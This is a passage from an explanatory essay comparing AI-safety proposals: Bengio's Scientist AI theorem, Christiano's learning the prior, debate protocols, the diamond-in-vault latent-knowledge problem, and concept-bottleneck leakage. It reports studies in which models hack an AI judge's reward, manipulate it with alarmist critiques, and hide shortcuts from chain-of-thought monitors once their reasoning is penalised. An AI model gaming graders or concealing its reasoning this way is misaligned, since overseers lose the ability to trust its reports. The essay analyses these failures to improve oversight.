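Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, based on symmetry. In a simplified form of their example, a number goes up or down by one each day, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a rise is self-fulfilling. A forecaster that wanted the number to reach 10 would favour a rise whenever the number was below 10. But if nothing in the past distinguishes the two directions, a forecaster without preferences must give mirror-image answers when "up" and "down" are swapped. If it gives a 60% chance of a rise at −5, it must give a 40% chance at +5, so it can't push the number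 towards 10 from both places.

It could still push the number towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap. It proves that the Bayesian posterior passes the symmetry test for every such swap that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, and it requires the training process to treat mirror-image Predictors alike. The paper concedes that this would be hard to certify by watching what a system does, but developers can at least read their own training code to see whether it uses outcomes.

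### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training might accidentally produce a Predictor that steers the world, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. The paper's main theorem is about this possibility.

The theorem assumes that the Predictor works behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the user gets the answer and if the user doesn't. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer.

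A *dangerous Predictor* is one that, despite the guardrail, multiplies the odds of the specified harm by more than a factor the designers have set, compared with withholding every answer. To do that, it would usually have to underestimate the harm on many separate questions.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

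- *R_shell* describes the randomly initialised networks from which training starts. It is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band.
- *C_bad* describes the effect of training. It is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

The theorem holds at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here is an example with two bands. All the numbers are invented.

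| Loss band | Chance that training ends there | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 2 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Low | 90% | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |

R_shell is 2 in a million, from the high band, and C_bad is 50, from the low band, so the bound is 100 in a million. The actual probability is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 47 in a million, which is below the bound. The proof works the same way in general. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

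The arithmetic is sound, but the bound is useful only if the two numbers are small enough. If C_bad in this example were 500,000 instead of 50, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but it also says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

#### Why R_shell might be small

The argument is that serious harm takes coordination. The paper imagines a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any single one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

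0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper calls the figures illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figures depend almost entirely on independence. A Predictor that wrongly believed conversation can't damage anyone's health would make all 10,000 errors at once. If one in a hundred Predictors believed that, the fraction would be 1 in 100. The paper replies that such a broad error would usually raise the loss and move the Predictor to another band. That helps only if the training questions cover the subject well, which is why the paper also requires training to give real weight to safety questions. It concedes in an appendix that the argument could fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

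Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a more intuitive reason: "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" This is reassuring about typical random networks, which can't do anything. But R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, and the few random networks that fall in those bands are already good predictors. The argument therefore has to cover these networks too, as the paper acknowledges.

#### Why C_bad might be small

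Training never uses consequences, so it cannot directly select for the dangerous Predictors. Their share can grow only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something training does reward, such as accuracy.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post about predictors in general, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. One reader objected that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by confining an ambitious agent. But the fitting could itself favour a model with goals. If so, C_bad might be large even though nobody had rewarded the model for the consequences of its outputs.

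Bengio and colleagues answer that a network with its own goal would still have to either show that goal in its explanations or make a coordinated set of wrong predictions, which the loss would penalise. This argument is reasonable for errors on questions like those in training, but weaker for a network that goes wrong only in rare situations, since those errors would hardly affect the loss.

So the main claims have quite different standing:

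| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued informally |
| With enough training, the Predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| The posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The last two assumptions give a simpler result that doesn't involve C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior and be just as safe. The theorem is meant for the imperfect Predictors people would actually have.

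### Honest and still wrong

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement accompanying the paper, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee." It covers one risk, that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals.

The argument doesn't show that the posterior is right. Suppose every record of the spillway gate comes from tests in dry weather, and the posterior therefore puts the risk of a jam too low. A perfect Predictor would give the same low figure, and the guardrail would accept it. The Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous, because the definition of danger measures harm by the posterior's estimates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the data are good enough to reveal a hazard is a separate question.

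The result also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the conclusions. Even if the developer has no stake in the answer, the people who supply the evidence may. Contextualization offers some protection against a contractor who lies, because the lie enters the data as a claim. It offers less against one who hands over accurate test results but only from dry days.

Another assumption concerns the guardrail, which judges one answer at a time. If each of a thousand answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.001, every one might pass, but together they would multiply the odds by about 2.7. According to the paper, anyone using the system would have to check or assume that these combined risks stay within the overall limit.

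The result also doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or groups of Predictors that interact. The gap for agents matters because they are easy to build. A program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the most likely one. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this as a criticism, Bengio replied that LawZero intends to build agents roughly this way, with the guardrail checking each action for harm. He hopes to extend the mathematics to such agents. Until then, the case for a disinterested author applies to the Predictor's forecasts and explanations, and a planner that searches them for favourable errors is a separate problem.

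### Objections to learning without acting

Some published criticism addresses versions of the proposal from before July 2026. In *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong contributor argues that no system can find the correct causal model without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions. On this view, Scientist AI would always trail systems that can experiment. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The contributor answered that a system relying on these would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

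The objection is right about any question nobody has tested, such as whether a generator would keep the spillway gate from jamming. But Scientist AI could learn from experiments other people have run, and Bengio and colleagues build in the assumption that causes come before effects. Where two theories fit equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over them rather than seek an answer. This makes it a less capable scientist, but an honest "we can't tell yet" would help an operator decide whether to pay for a test.

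Raymond D makes a different objection, that even a system with no hidden goals can have something equivalent to persistent goals wherever its world model doesn't match reality. Suppose the Predictor overestimates the risk of jams at every reservoir in the country. Operators would keep water levels low everywhere, year after year, much as if the system had that goal. Consequence invariance removes the reward for such a pattern, but it doesn't prevent systematic errors. An overseer would have to find this error as in any model, by comparing forecasts with what happens.

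### Experiments

The July paper reports no experiments, but it describes how to look for evidence against its claims. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove it is small, because the search might have missed them. Researchers could also test whether the signals that guide training, such as gradients, can be used to pick out the dangerous networks. If so, C_bad may be large.

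In the spring of 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned two comparisons. In one, it would train small models from scratch, perhaps with fewer than 10 billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI method, measuring deception and ability along the way. Measuring ability had already proved difficult. Most of the open models LawZero tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks.

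Further training of an existing model is much cheaper, and Bengio expects it could produce a usable guardrail quickly. But it gives up the mathematical guarantee, because training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people rather than from a random network. Bengio thinks the result would probably still be safe, and hopes that good measurements will persuade someone to spend the billions of dollars needed to train a full-scale model from scratch. The first Scientist AI that people rely on may therefore lack that guarantee.

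## The case for human judgment: score the model by how plausible people find it

Bengio's suggested prior favours theories that take few bits to write down. An older proposal instead relies on people's sense of what is plausible. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano describes an AI system searching for a text that people find believable and can use to make good predictions. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gave a simpler account of it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

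The cases with known answers often differ from the cases people care about. Christiano's example is a neural network trained on forecasts from the past few years and then used to answer questions about the coming years. Its answers depend partly on accidents of training, such as which solution the training method finds most easily. A thoughtful person who had studied all the old forecasts might do better, but nobody can study billions of examples. Christiano therefore proposes having the AI system search the data for lessons, while people judge how plausible those lessons are and what they imply.

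### A score made of human judgments

Call the text z, a question x and its answer y. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is the probability people give to z before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the answer y if they assume z is true. The sum runs over all the examples with known answers, and people only have to consider one example at a time.

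Christiano imagines z as a few pages of forecasting models, background assumptions and estimates. For an epidemic, z might include "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3", where R0 is the average number of people an early case infects. So z can be an explicit world model that includes uncertainty, such as the three-line reservoir program.

Barnes sets out the training in four steps:

1. People rate how plausible various texts are, and how likely various answers are if a text is true. Models learn to imitate these ratings.
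2. A search finds the text that scores best according to the imitating models.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people rate those too, and the developers retrain the models.
4. People use the winning text to answer some of the new questions, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

The model in step 4 trains on a random sample of the questions it will face, so it never has to extrapolate from old cases to new ones. People do the extrapolating, using z. But the guarantee covers only average quality. One reader pointed out that a model could behave well on N sample questions and still give a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions. Christiano agreed and said that developers would need other methods for failures that rare.

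### Huskies on grass

In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photos happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and that people using either of the texts below would give each correct label a probability of 0.9.

| Text | Prior | Log prior | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
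| A husky is any dog in a photo whose bottom half is mostly white | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −10.5 | −22.0 |

Although the data can't separate the two texts, people who have never seen a husky can, because they know that breeds differ in how the dogs look, not in where they stand. Given the wolf text, they will also label a husky on grass correctly.

The prior gives the wolf text a fixed lead of 6.9, though, while the fit term grows with the number of photos. If the snow text let people give the correct label a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.9, it would score −14.6 and win. With a million photos, 0.90001 would be enough. Snow may well be easier to recognise than a wolf-like face, and then the shortcut would predict the labelled photos better. A Bayesian would accept the result, since strong evidence should overcome a prior. Human plausibility therefore protects best when the shortcut and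 the truth fit about equally well.

The scheme also rewards the author for being candid. Christiano stresses that the imitating models are trained only to predict what a person would conclude from z, not to predict the data, so any fact that improves the predictions has to be in z. An author that leaves power cuts out of a reservoir model will score lower if some of the records come from months when the gate had a backup generator, because people using the model will expect too many jams in those months. If the gate never had a generator, the omission doesn't lower the score, and the case for doubt starts from such omissions.

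### A search for what people overrate

People sometimes find false accounts convincing, especially ones that fit what they have seen. Searching for the most plausible account makes this worse. Suppose one false account in 10,000 strikes people as a thousand times more plausible than it should. Someone who reads ten accounts probably won't see one, but a search through a million will find about a hundred and rank them at the top.

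Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this effect with an AI judge in place of a person. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. Accuracy against the true answers, which they used only for measurement, peaked at about 73% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The reward kept rising during this decline, so without the true answers they would not have known when to stop training.

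In Barnes's third step, people keep rating whatever the search finds, which is a partial defence. The new ratings correct a model that imitates people badly, but not a mistake that people themselves make. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that repeatedly updating the judge will keep working as AI systems become more capable.

### A text too large to read

The dog example needs only a sentence or two per breed, but a text that held everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long. Barnes considers making z an annotated neural network instead, with notes such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". An author could then label a snow detector as a husky detector without making the network fit the data any worse. To catch the false label, people would have to notice that the detector takes no input from ears, tail or coat.

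Christiano's original post suggests that z could be a whole library, or even a text of trillions of words that nobody ever writes out, with a model supplying any passage on request. In later comments on the post, he was less optimistic. z has to be as useful as a trained network's weights, which already condense the data. It would therefore probably be about as large as the network and might look "quite a lot like the weights". At one number per second, reading ten billion weights would take more than 300 years. Finding such a z might also be much harder than training an ordinary network.

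To help people judge a large z, Christiano suggests debate, a method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Here they would debate what to predict about x if everything in z were true, each citing a few passages, and they could debate the plausibility of z in the same way. If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, 30 rounds can narrow a billion steps to one, which the person can check. But this works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the error.

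### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement halfway through. Barnes and Christiano could counter this trick by questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

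They found no answer to the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a wrong conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step. In their logical version, a debater who wants to defend a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. The debater then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but identifying it requires finding out whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere.

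A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and in both cases the judge will usually see a step that checks out. An expert may find the bad argument suspicious, but that suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to explain to a judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They thought many important decisions would not meet this condition.

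They suggested learning the prior for what AI systems know from patterns in data, because debate is better suited to step-by-step reasoning. But learning the prior needs debate once the written model, z, is too large to read, so we can't simply use one proposal where the other fails. A flood model with a thousand assumptions could contain one false assumption that reverses the forecast, and the debaters might not know which one.

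### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one smaller claim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round tests the estimator's probability against its estimates for the next set of claims, and the last round tests it against human judgment.

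Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false, which is enough to reject the conclusion. To profit, the prover has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. If it picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

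0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the error from everyone, itself included, earns the prover nothing.

The main theorem shows that an estimator can do this against any prover with limited extra computation. An honest prover can still win if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10.

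Stability matters because the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. If ρ is 10 and d is 5, the payoff is one millionth, and keeping the estimator's errors smaller than that takes a lot of computation. The bound on this computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. This factor is about a billion when q is 10.

If every usable argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the protocol rejects the conclusion. That is the safer mistake, but it would count against many good world models. A forecast that draws on 50 rain gauges might pass, while one that depends on a long chain of causes might not. An earlier version of the paper had a definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

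The theorem also describes ideal play, which training may not produce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators, which settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others stopped conveying useful information.

### What researchers have built

Nobody seems to have built the full scheme. Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and the later *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a plan. The *CauScientist* loop uses a similar score, but it counts the model's parameters, whereas Christiano would ask people how plausible they find the model.

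Debate has received more testing. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. With a weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

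The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may cut out detail that the judge needs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

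These results make debate a more credible aid for checking what follows from z, at least where the reasoning resembles mathematics. They help much less with judging Prior(z), because there is no established correct answer for how plausible a theory of epidemics or floods should seem before the data come in. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that researchers could measure progress on such questions by using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. In Christiano's scheme, overseers would then have to trust another AI system's judgment of what is plausible.

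## The case for doubt: a readable model need not say what its author knows

Learning the prior, a scheme proposed by Paul Christiano, doesn't penalise leaving out information if people predict just as well without it. Christiano later examined such omissions with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in 2021.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls the doors, locks and other machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system includes a *predictor*, a neural network that predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a possible series of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another network learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage that network rates highest.

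People can follow some plans, but others are so complicated that people can judge them only by the predicted footage. One of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The owner could add more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues think an arrangement is unstable if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor must account for any tampering to predict the footage correctly, so the obvious remedy is to extract that information from it. Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weaker AI system might run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see.

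At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and reports that.

| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
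| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief tampers in a way no viewer could detect | No | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which people can't add to the training data because they would label it incorrectly. The reporters have the same loss on all the other rows. If people sometimes mislabel the easier cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

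### Attempts to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker looks for a situation in which the proposal would fail. One plausible failure defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely.

The builder might have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what happened and can supply correct labels for cases that would deceive a viewer. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this viewer gives a wrong answer in training, but one that imitates an extremely patient viewer, who checks all 100, answers correctly. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

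The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that training a neural network may be a more efficient way to gain predictive knowledge than doing science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far more resources to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does. With fixed resources, a system trained only to predict could then remain better at prediction than the people and their assistants.

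The builder's third proposal is learning the prior, which searches directly for the account of the world that lets people predict best. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that every other difficulty with it can be solved, but they still worry that the best account might not contain anything people would recognise as a diamond.

### When the author's concepts are not ours

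To make this worry precise, they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a *Bayesian network*, a graph like the reservoir's with its probability rules filled in.

The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. These are different concepts, but a short program can translate between them by searching the points for the diamond and reporting which of the three values applies.

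Other mismatches could be much harder to bridge. An AI system might forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without any variable for what an individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the AI system's variables match nothing people would call a concept. They point out that researchers who look inside large language models recognise some of the structures they find but fail to recognise many others.

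Christiano and colleagues also ask the reader to imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with enough computing power to run it. The code would be a complete and perfectly accurate world model, and we could use it to watch ourselves on video. But to learn whether a diamond is really in a vault, whatever a camera there shows, we would first have to find which parts of the simulation correspond to the diamond. People might manage that in a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues want a general method for recognising it, but they don't have one.

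This is a problem for explicit world models even when the author withholds nothing. An overseer could have everything the author knows, in code that runs and predicts correctly, and still be unable to use it to answer a simple question.

Since better labels might not be enough, Christiano and colleagues also tried to favour the direct translator by penalising features of the reporter itself. Three of their ideas show the difficulty:

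| Penalise the reporter for | Why this might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translation needs only the meaning of human concepts, while imitation needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a big enough predictor, the translation becomes the more complex of the two |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating people may take little work on the training cases |
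| Relying on the predictor's final steps | The translator can use the variables for the diamond before the predictor has finished the footage | What people will believe may become clear before what will happen |

For the last failure, they describe a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save computation by reporting what viewers will believe.

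These failures are all possible, but Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely they are. They concede that no real neural network will be a tidy Bayesian network, though they doubt that a messier one would be easier to train to be honest. They were also fairly hopeful and expected significant progress by the end of 2022. Their argument shows that accurate predictions and correct answers to checkable questions don't guarantee honest answers to uncheckable ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often training would produce a human simulator.

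### The better model may stay in the weights

An AI system that writes a world model may have a better one in its own weights, the numbers adjusted during training. This would be true even if the AI were trying to help, because a short program can't hold everything a large network has learned.

Suppose an AI system writes the reservoir program with a 20% chance that the gate jams in each storm. Its own network can tell from the weather data which storms will cut the power. It forecasts an 80% chance of a jam in those storms and no chance in the rest. In the next 20 storms the power fails five times, and the gate jams in four of those five. The program gives this record a probability of

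0.2⁴ × 0.8¹⁶

while the network's own forecasts give it

0.8⁴ × 0.2

which is about 1,800 times higher. The program was right about the overall jam rate, but an operator who compared the two sets of forecasts would find out that the author knew something it hadn't written down.

This comparison takes little effort, and overseers should make it whenever the author can also forecast directly. A large gap is a good reason to reject the program or ask for another. But a small gap doesn't show that the program includes everything its author knows. A program for the vault could match the network frame for frame and still leave out the tampering. The comparison also works only if the author makes its direct forecasts honestly, which is doubtful if it has a stake in getting the program accepted.

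### Do named concepts force knowledge into the open?

LawZero hopes to prevent this by making predictions pass through variables with ordinary names. Machine-learning researchers have tried the same idea on a smaller scale with *concept bottleneck models*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the two parts of such a model. The first takes an input, such as a picture, and scores several named concepts, and the second predicts the answer from those scores. For a camera above the reservoir, the concepts might be "heavy rain", "debris in the water" and "power on at the gate". If the operator can see that the power is off, correcting that score should correct the forecast too.

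In practice the scores often carry information that their names don't cover, which researchers call *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that had to decide whether a picture showed a man and used the score for "young" to carry the name of a basketball team. The team name helped it get the right answer, and none of the named concepts covered it. Nobody had trained the network to conceal anything. Leakage doesn't make the answers any worse, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it.

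*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits two 2021 papers, one by Margeloiu and colleagues and one by Mahinpei and colleagues, with describing this problem. Some later designs, including one by Havasi and colleagues in 2022, give the extra information a separate route by passing the second part of the model an unlabelled summary of the input along with the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats this route as another form of leakage, but reports that closing it can make the predictions much worse. The named concepts in those models evidently didn't include everything the task required.

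Another remedy is to let the second part see only a yes or no for each concept, which leaves less room for extra information. *Concept embedding models* instead represent each concept with many numbers. Their designers wanted more accuracy without losing readability, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that these representations tend to leak more.

Most measurements of leakage compare what a concept's score reveals about the answer with what the concept's true value would reveal. If C is the true value, Ĉ the score and Y the answer, there is leakage when

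I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. To take invented numbers, suppose someone who knows for certain whether it is raining hard can predict overflows correctly 80% of the time. If the "heavy rain" score allows 90%, it must contain something besides rain.

These measurements are still rough. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested theirs mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much leaked. They found that its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two measures to four designs, with one training run for each:

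| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design looks best on leakage because it predicts the answer from the picture instead of from its concepts. The concepts stay clean because the prediction doesn't need them. An overseer who read them would learn what the picture shows, but not why the model gave its answer. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

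So the experience with concept bottlenecks suggests that naming the variables is not enough to reveal a model's knowledge. This evidence applies less directly to a finished program. Once a computer runs the reservoir program without the AI system that wrote it, every forecast has to come from the code rather than the AI's weights. The names in the code may still be misleading, and the program may forecast worse than the AI does, but the overseer has the whole model that produces the forecasts.

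### What happens when the written reasoning is graded

Leakage arises even when nobody grades the explanation. Recent AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or other AI systems check it for misconduct. This reasoning shows what can happen when training puts pressure on an account that overseers rely on, although it is not a world model.

Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain the policy with a training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, which earn the reward without properly doing the task, was also applied to the reasoning. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main ones:

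- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the total rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the model took 126 at the end and didn't mention 46. The unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

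In a comparable run where Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, it is direct evidence that rewarding an account for how it looks can make it less candid while the behaviour gets worse.

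An overseer who trains an AI system to write acceptable world models could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the operator's reviewers reject any program that includes a power cut, because planning for one means paying for a generator, and the rejections count against the author in training. The author might learn to count power cuts as part of a general jam rate. It would be safer to use the reviewers' findings only to decide whether to accept a program, not to set the author's reward.

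### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

In Google's run, the reasoning at least remained useful for catching some of the shortcuts. Researchers often ask instead whether reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *monitorable* if someone who reads it can detect the behaviour in question better than a simple baseline would. They argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or the reverse.

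In the first study, an AI system examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanied the step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern in 59 cases changed the verdict in 15, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated step affected the answer.

Li and colleagues then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a correct reference answer. Their grades exactly matched those of human experts on 42% of the analyses, while always answering "correct" would have matched on 53%. Across the analyses of three AI systems, they marked only 4 of 34 wrong ones as incorrect, even though they had all the information they needed. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a description of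 a memory error that couldn't happen, because the functions involved all stop at the same point in the text.

In the second study, by contrast, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Li and colleagues had added these hints, attributed to an authority, to factual questions. But a rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the behaviour failed, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning was faithful.

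An overseer therefore needs to check whether a written world model contains what its author used to make predictions, and whether the people or AI systems reviewing it can spot an error that matters.

### LawZero's reply

Bengio and colleagues address the problem of latent knowledge directly but claim to solve only part of it. They respond in two main ways.

The first is that the stated variables have to affect the final answer. When the system uses the Explainer, the Predictor's probabilities for the intermediate statements feed into that answer. Training adjusts the Predictor according to how well the whole chain accounts for the data. A rationale that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent with one another, which the training loss penalises.

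The second is that language fixes what the variables mean. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI system whose internal variables have no names, so nobody knows which ones represent the diamond. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI partly avoids this problem because its latent variables are sentences. The same words appear in the training data and in the questions, so a new sentence gets its meaning from the system's general grasp of language. And because the data distinguish what someone said from what is true, a user can ask about the diamond itself instead of about what a person would say.

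This is a good answer to the simplest version of the human simulator. LawZero's data would record that the vault's camera produced a certain image, not that the diamond was there. The Predictor would have to treat the diamond's presence and tampering as possible explanations of the image. A reporter trained on people's labels is not similarly prompted to distinguish these explanations.

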